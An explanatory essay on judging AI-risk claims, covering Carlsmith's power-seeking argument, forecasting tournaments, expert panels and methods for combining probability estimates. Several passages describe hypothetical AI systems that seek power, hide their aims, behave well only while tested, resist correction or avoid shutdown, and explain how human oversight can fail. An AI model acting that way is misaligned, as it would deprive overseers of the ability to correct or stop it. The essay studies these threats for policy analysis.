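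Hinton's argument failed because of the steps he left out. Radiologists do much more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Demand also grew, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper, and caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Even if software had taken over all the image reading, a 56 per cent rise in the rest of their work would have kept radiologists as busy as before (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

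Hinton later told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* in The Decoder, he admitted that he had expected change too soon but maintained that he was right about its direction. That is a fair defence of his capability forecast, but not of his advice about training. The physician in The New Republic knew students who chose other careers because of such predictions.

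Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because of legal protections, which governments can change and many occupations lack. Their survival is therefore a weaker sign for other workers than it looks, although Gans finds it encouraging. Hinton was roughly right about the technology and wrong about how hospitals would respond to it. People also cite his remark to discredit his later warnings about AI catastrophe, but his mistake is mainly a reason to distrust the parts of those warnings that predict how institutions will behave. It is a much weaker reason to doubt his predictions of what AI will be able to do.

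### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to set out the case for an AI catastrophe step by step. Carlsmith considers only one route, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. His central worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek power and resist correction.

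Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The percentages below are his. The last column is a judgment about the evidence in late 2026, and other people might classify that evidence differently.

| Premise | Probability | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Extrapolated from progress so far |
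| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Partly observed, since companies already sell AI that plans and acts |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Theoretical, with some support from tests of current systems |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Theoretical |
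| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Theoretical |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Mostly a value judgment |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but did not change the figures for each premise, so a reader cannot tell from the paper which premise he had become more worried about.

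A journalist could easily turn that revised estimate into the claim the minister heard by leaving out the 2070 date and the restriction to power-seeking systems, and by replacing a permanent loss of power with the end of humanity. People might survive the outcome Carlsmith describes. On his original figures, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent overall but about 8 per cent if one assumes that the systems get built (5.1 ÷ 0.65). Two experts who quote these different figures may therefore seem to disagree when they hold the same view.

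Carlsmith's reasons are more useful to a reviewer than his percentages. He gave premise 2 only 80 per cent because collections of specialised tools might do most of what people want from AI, without any one system planning for itself. On premise 3, he thought that training might remove much of the power-seeking developers could observe, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults. But a system might hide its aims, or competition might push a company to deploy one it had doubts about. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the defeat of humanity, and that governments might act after seeing damage on that scale.

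Small disagreements about the premises have a large combined effect. If every figure is ten percentage points lower, the product falls to 1.6 per cent. If every figure is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100 per cent, it rises to 12.7 per cent. Two people could therefore differ by no more than 20 percentage points on each premise and almost eightfold on the conclusion. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave an even wider range, from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

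Some premises deserve more attention than others. Raising either of the 40 per cent figures to 50 increases the product from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent, while making premise 6 certain increases it only to 5.4. An adviser with a week to study the argument should therefore focus on whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people could stop one that misbehaved.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as a set of related claims. It lists separately the claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. Separating this claim is useful because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only while people are testing it, and because researchers can look for this awareness in existing systems.

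### How multiplication misleads in both directions

People tend to overlook how quickly a chain of likely steps becomes unlikely. Six steps that each have an 80 per cent chance all happen only 26 per cent of the time. Detail makes a story easier to picture and so more convincing, but each added detail is one more thing that has to be true. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

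The opposite error is to set the probability of each step too low, which compounds the error when the probabilities are multiplied. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low.

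The likely mistake was to treat the stages as separate coin tosses. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of passing any stage, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. His chance of passing the first stage is 50 per cent. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so his chance of passing the second is 82 per cent. The chance of passing all six stages is about 27 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent if each were a separate coin toss.

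The same problem arises with AI. Premise 5 assumes a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have turned out to be weak and warnings have gone unheeded. An adviser who pictures today's world instead will put the probability too low. Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine such a world. He also noted that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so their answer falls as the list of premises grows. An analyst who never goes above 90 per cent will give ten assumptions a joint probability of at most 35 per cent, even if all ten are nearly certain.

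A low product can also understate the risk because there may be other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. If there were four independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 18.5 per cent, and ruling out one route would remove only part of that risk.

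There is no formula for the right number of steps. Carlsmith tried a version of his argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent, but he didn't think this was much of a check, because he was already used to the longer version. A better check would be for a second person to divide up the argument without seeing the first person's figures, and for both to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly. If either person's direct estimate is far from the product of their probabilities for the steps, at least one of those two figures is wrong.

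### When the average and the middle estimate disagree

Suppose that a disaster requires two steps, and that the true chance of each is either 1 per cent or 99 per cent, with nothing to show which. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. The two steps have four equally likely combinations, in which the chance of disaster is about 0.01, 1, 1 and 98 per cent. The mean of these is also 25 per cent, but the median, or middle value, is only about 1 per cent, because a single unlikely step is enough to make the disaster unlikely.

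Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's argument. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a modified version, which assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied those answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or more. Their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average, was 1.6 per cent. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

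The arithmetic is correct, but 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean, which is the wrong figure for most decisions. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound, with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing today, or cracked, with a 40 per cent chance. The geometric mean is 2 per cent, but a driver who can't tell which kind of bridge it is has a 20 per cent chance of falling into the river. A government that doesn't know whether the risk from AI is high or low is in the same position and should use the ordinary mean, which Bates puts at perhaps 15 per cent. The geometric mean is easier to defend for pooling forecasts from people with similar knowledge. Bates thought the spread of results mattered more than any average and did not want readers to place much weight on the 1.6 per cent.

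The 5,000 results are also mixtures of different people's opinions, so it is doubtful that they describe possible worlds. A result that combines one person's optimism about the third step with another's pessimism about the fifth may represent a view that nobody holds. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the rest, random mixing produces too few very high and very low results. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated in this way. The model's structure may also be wrong. Bates searched for arguments with a probability on every step and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. The model also assumes that developers build just one such AI, but containing the first would not guarantee that anyone could contain the next.

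The spread of results is still useful because it shows where more knowledge would help most. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave an average of 76 per cent for the step in which AI goes on to disempower humanity, compared with 57 per cent for the whole group. This gap accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. Research on whether people could contain a misbehaving system would therefore address the main disagreement. An official given only a single figure for the risk should ask what kind of average it is and how far apart the underlying answers were.

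### The same steps for a claim of safety

Reassuring claims are often just as vague as alarming ones. One example is the claim that AI cannot threaten humanity because people will always be able to switch it off, which does not specify the time period, the systems or the people. For the claim to hold, operators must notice that something is wrong, someone with authority must accept the consequences of stopping the system, the shutdown must reach every copy, and everyone else who runs a similar system must do the same. If each of these has an independent 95 per cent chance, all four hold about 81 per cent of the time. "Always" would therefore be false, though other safeguards might prevent a catastrophe in some of the remaining 19 per cent of cases.

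There is some evidence that operators may not notice. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms using software that marked suspicious areas, and a new group read the same films without it. The specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while the unaided group found 68 per cent. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because many doctors took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clear. The trial was small, the software was primitive by present standards, and inattentive doctors are a different problem from an AI system that conceals its aims. But the trial shows that supervision can fail even when the supervisors are skilled and the system is not trying to deceive them. An organisation that relies on human oversight can test that oversight by planting errors for its operators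 to catch and by timing a shutdown drill.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the same method to check arguments from both sides. The first was a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The second was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For each, they asked whether the argument was coherent, whether it rested on evidence, whether its simplifications were accurate enough for the decision, and whether outside sources agreed with it or the disagreement had an explanation.

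Barrett and colleagues found that the method worked for both, though with different kinds of evidence. When uncertainty is low, the evidence may be direct measurements of a system, but a claim about AI that nobody has built depends more on theory, which itself needs support. Their trial was limited because they applied the method themselves and have not yet tested whether it helps decision-makers understand the arguments better.

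### Who gains from the claim

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a reply on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, disputes this, as does *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, published by Rad AI, a company whose software helps radiologists write reports. Katz pays radiologists' salaries, AuntMinnie has radiologists among its readers, and Rad AI needs them as customers. All three could be sincere, but their positions also suit their interests.

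The interests in the debate about long-range AI risk are more mixed. AI laboratories may profit both from warnings about AI in general and from assurances that their own models are under control, which protect sales. Restrictions on development would cost their investors money but might benefit investors in firms that test or insure AI. Campaigners raise funds more easily when people are frightened. Titotal suggests that safety researchers may be drawn to high estimates of the risk because they would rather be saving humanity than working on technical software problems.

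Critics of the warnings have interests too. A professor who has called the danger a fantasy for ten years has a reputation to defend. An organisation that campaigns against biased hiring software competes with groups working on long-range risk for grants and ministers' attention. Even careful analysts usually have interests of their own. Carlsmith disclosed that he had chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and that the people he discussed it with most were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. Bates wrote for a prize contest whose sponsor had said that an estimate as low as 3 per cent would be a major change to its views.

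None of this shows that any of them is wrong. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, a minister who hears the claim should not think the product any safer or more dangerous than she did before. An interest reduces the weight that a person's word deserves, but it does not affect an argument whose steps other people can check. For example, Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1 per cent regardless of who paid for the paper. A government that ignored everyone with something to gain would also have hardly anyone to consult, since most people who know the subject well make their living from it.

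When a claimant has a motive, leaders can ask for evidence that does not depend on trusting the claimant. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* is a press release about the company's study of its own product, covering more than 237,000 scans. The company reports that its models found on average about 40 per cent more of the conditions tested for, as confirmed by expert radiologists. These reviewers did not know whether a finding came from the software or from the original doctor, which is a better reason to take the result seriously than the company's enthusiasm. A hospital with no stake in the product could also repeat the comparison on its own scans.

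Statements against interest also deserve more weight than convenient ones, if they really are against interest. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of AI replacing radiologists never made much sense. Chang sells AI, but he sells it to radiologists, so the remark is not clearly against his interest. Self-interest is less likely to explain agreement between people whose interests conflict. If a laboratory and its fiercest critic both accept a step in the argument, an adviser can usually spend her time checking other steps.

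## Using expert surveys and forecasts that disagree

An adviser who has broken a claim into steps still needs probabilities for the steps that nobody can observe, and she will find many published estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI. Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 per cent. These estimates are hard to compare because many of these people gave no time frame and they did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

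Surveys and forecasting tournaments remove some of this confusion by asking everyone the same question. The most thorough ones on AI risk come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Leaders can learn from them how much informed people disagree and about what, but not who is right about an event that may be decades away.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. They estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote down their reasons and spent months trying to persuade one another. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, the institute offered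 bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting the other participants' estimates.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.25 per cent or less and another quarter at 12 per cent or more, a 48-fold gap. An official who reads that "AI experts put the risk at 3 per cent" therefore learns very little about what any one AI expert thinks.

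According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), confirms that neither side substantially changed the other's views. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a person's estimate for AI may partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

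The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and nobody knows how those experts would have answered.

### The same forecasts three years later

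By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced faster than either the domain experts or the superforecasters expected. Its AI comparison covered three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, the domain experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

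The experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts had expected faster change in both fields, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. The four AI results also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence for the experts than four unrelated successes would be.

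Individual forecasters of both kinds easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change is useless to a minister who worries about catastrophe, because it will fail when one happens, however accurate it was before.

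The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but it could not do so with these results. The study therefore gives leaders no basis for saying that "the best forecasters" think the danger is small or large. The results may be clearer after more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

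### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Open Philanthropy funded the study and recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

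The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything a sceptic had told them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

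The definition explains some of the disagreement. The study counted only extinction or a near-total collapse, in which for a million years either fewer than a million people survive or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. It excluded futures in which people survive but AI holds all the power, which Carlsmith's estimate includes. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1 per cent and the concerned group's was 32 per cent. When they asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed mostly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI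 displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The organisers also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, meaning questions whose answers would change a party's view of the risk. Staff and participants suggested about 250. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

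That figure is low partly because it is an average over both possible answers. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and gives a certain discovery a 20 per cent chance of being made. If it is made, she will raise her estimate to 3.4 per cent, and if not, she will lower it to 0.4 per cent. This is one of the more informative questions by the study's measure, but her estimate stays far below 20 per cent either way. A shocking event that everyone thought very unlikely could change people's estimates much more, but it would score poorly because the measure weights each answer by its probability.

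Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, our own, has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments made on a popular podcast by AI's leading proponents and critics, also finds that the two sides differ mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. This is mildly encouraging, since evidence can in principle settle a dispute about causes.

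The sceptics also took the risk seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another saw no reason for policy to respond differently to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25 per cent chance. A leader whose advisers give risk estimates that differ a hundredfold should ask each what the government ought to do, because they may disagree much less about that.

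### The 2026 panel

The tournament and the 2023 study collected their forecasts before most of today's AI systems existed. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios, one in which progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and one in which progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

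| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are not forecasts of extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about seven billion people alive. A government also can't use them to work out what it would gain by slowing AI down, because the two worlds behind the fivefold difference by 2100 may differ in other ways too, such as how hard the technical problems turn out to be. And a law that slowed one country's laboratories might not be enough to change the world's conditions from those in the second row of the table to those in the first.

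The same experts think smaller disasters are likely. Their median estimate was a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters' was 70 per cent. Emergency planners can use this forecast more easily than the one for 2100, because the two groups nearly agree on it and many of the likely causes, such as cyberattacks and failures in critical infrastructure, are familiar.

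The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an 80 per cent median chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If they do agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier.

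Some of the panel's short-run forecasts went out of date almost at once. In that survey the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and 3.1 hours before it closed on 11 May. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the top score on a hard coding test to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that the result was less dramatic than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had solved five problems and earlier models had together already solved three. The repeated underestimates of progress are still some reason to suspect that the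 2050 date is too late, but not a strong one, because AI could excel at coding tests long before it could do every office job.

### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also surveyed members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, as examples, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People seem to choose a number between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and to consider odds of one in millions after seeing examples of rare events.

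An employee of the institute suggested, in a discussion of its announcement, that the effect would be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If the format inflated experts' answers only a hundredfold, their 3 per cent would have been 0.03 per cent without it.

The slow and rapid scenarios raised another problem. The panel's first survey, in 2025, gave three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each panellist predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow. The institute at first reported these predicted shares as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

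Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no option to choose. The institute replied that choosing the slow scenario as the "best match" could also mean expecting slower progress, but agreed that it should have said so when it reported the results. It added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Because panellists read the description so differently, those who gave the same answer may have meant different things by it.

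Critics including titotal also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that she will win. The institute accepted this and had corrected the wording by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction matters to anyone who wants a single figure for the risk of catastrophe. Calculating one would mean weighting the estimates for slow and rapid progress by the probability of each scenario, and the 28 and 23 per cent figures can't be used as those weights because they are predicted vote shares.

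### The case against using such numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these estimates altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, but losing control of a superintelligent machine has no reference class. She can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no comparable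 theory of either exists. The forecaster's third option is to ask people to trust her judgment because of her record.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent track record. Two forecasters answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

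The numbers are so large because very few of the questions in this experiment concern rare events. Suppose a judge tests the second forecaster on 300 unrelated one-in-a-million dangers. She puts each at 1 per cent, so she expects about three to happen. If her figures were right, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none happened (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal her habit of overestimating rare dangers, but they would not show how well she judges AI, which is the more serious part of the objection.

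Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty if a forecaster calls an event impossible and it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom should bear the burden of proof.

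Narayanan and Kapoor base their political objection on that principle. A government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation they can examine, and "the forecasters said 3 per cent" does not explain anything. If ministers forbid companies to release AI models for anyone to download, the people who lose by the ban can reasonably ask for more. Officials may not even understand the number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to an estimate about a thousand times lower.

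### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials have to estimate the risk, even if they never state their estimate. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 0.1 per cent. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that many policy debates assume the risks are large enough to matter but that hardly anyone states a starting point. He says that publishing the experts' and superforecasters' figures gives people something to argue with, even if both groups are wrong.

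Using words instead of numbers is also risky, because people interpret the same words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast, and a minister can't tell from it whether they mean a slight increase or a large one.

Changes in a forecast can also be informative, even when the probability itself is doubtful. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent on 28 January 2022 and 70 per cent on 11 February. Commentators in well-known publications were still arguing that Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. This example shows that pooled judgment can be useful without a close precedent, but it is an easier case than AI because the forecasters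 had new evidence every week and learned the answer within three months.

A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The objection is right. An official who rejects the 3 per cent estimate as unfounded has one less reason to believe the risk is high, but she hasn't shown that the true figure is 0.003 per cent.

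Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better protection for hospital computer networks would qualify, since criminals attack them anyway. This test is excellent for finding measures that opponents can agree on, but it rejects a measure that does more good than harm only if the risk exceeds 1 per cent, even if the risk is really 5 per cent. A government that applied it to every proposal would in effect be assuming that the risk was negligible. The same commenter suggested that policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

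Another remedy is to give two numbers instead of one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The evidence directly supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, which CSET calls the "belief", and is compatible with a chance of up to four in six, the "plausibility". A single estimate of, say, one in three would hide how much depends on the unseen faces. Most of what determines the risk of AI catastrophe is unknown, so the two numbers would be far apart. A wide range is harder to use in a budget, but it describes the state of knowledge better than a single figure such as 3 per cent.

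The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and they want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, as the tournament did. A government can reasonably use estimates of the probability of catastrophe to compare risks, find out where its advisers disagree and notice when they change their minds. But it should not justify restricting people by such an estimate alone.

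### Reading a forecast

A few habits protect a reader from most of the mistakes described here:

- Quote a number only with the outcome it was given for. In the 2022 tournament, changing "extinction" to "the death of a tenth of humanity" quadrupled the AI experts' median.
- Find out how the organisers chose the participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 specialists in AI risk, and its research team warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.
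- Ask the forecaster to restate a small probability as odds. If 0.1 per cent feels low to her and 1 in 1,000 feels high, she doesn't have a settled estimate.
- Check when the forecasters answered, and what AI systems could do at the time.
- Count independent opinions only. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with far less disagreement than among human experts. Kauk warns that the models probably echo published polls in their training data, so their agreement adds almost nothing to those polls.

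### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose a department has six advisers and wants one figure for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The estimates below come from the end of the 2023 study and are the lowest, middle and highest in each group. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Adviser | Probability | Odds |
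|---|---|---|
| Lowest sceptic | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| Middle sceptic | 0.12% | 0.0012 |
| Highest sceptic | 2% | 0.0204 |
| Lowest concerned | 2.4% | 0.0246 |
| Middle concerned | 20% | 0.25 |
| Highest concerned | 55% | 1.22 |

The mean, the sum of the probabilities divided by six, is 13.3 per cent. The median, halfway between the third and fourth estimates, is 2.2 per cent. To find the geometric mean of odds, the department multiplies the six odds together and takes the sixth root, which is about 0.0075. It then divides that result by one plus itself to turn it back into a probability, 0.75 per cent.

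The last method uses odds because geometric means of probabilities are inconsistent. The geometric mean of the six probabilities of catastrophe is 0.6 per cent, and that of the six probabilities of no catastrophe is 84 per cent. The two should add up to 100 per cent but add up to only about 85. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives probabilities that always add up to 100 per cent.

The three methods also react differently when one adviser changes her mind:

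| Method | Original result | Lowest adviser says 0.1% | Highest adviser says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.3% | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Median | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.75% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

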